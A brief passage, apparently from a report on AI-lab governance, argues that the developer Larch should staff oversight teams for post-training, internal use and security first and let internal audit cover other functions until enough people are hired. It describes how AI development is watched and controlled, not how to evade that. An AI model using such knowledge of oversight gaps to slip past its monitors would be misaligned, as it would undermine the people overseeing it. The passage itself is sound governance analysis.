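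If Larch couldn't find 47 good people, it would do better to start with fewer teams than to fill every place with whoever was available. It could start with the teams for post-training, internal use and security, which need 24 people under the weighted formula, and the two-person team for unowned problems. Internal audit could cover the remaining functions until Larch had recruited enough people to watch them properly.
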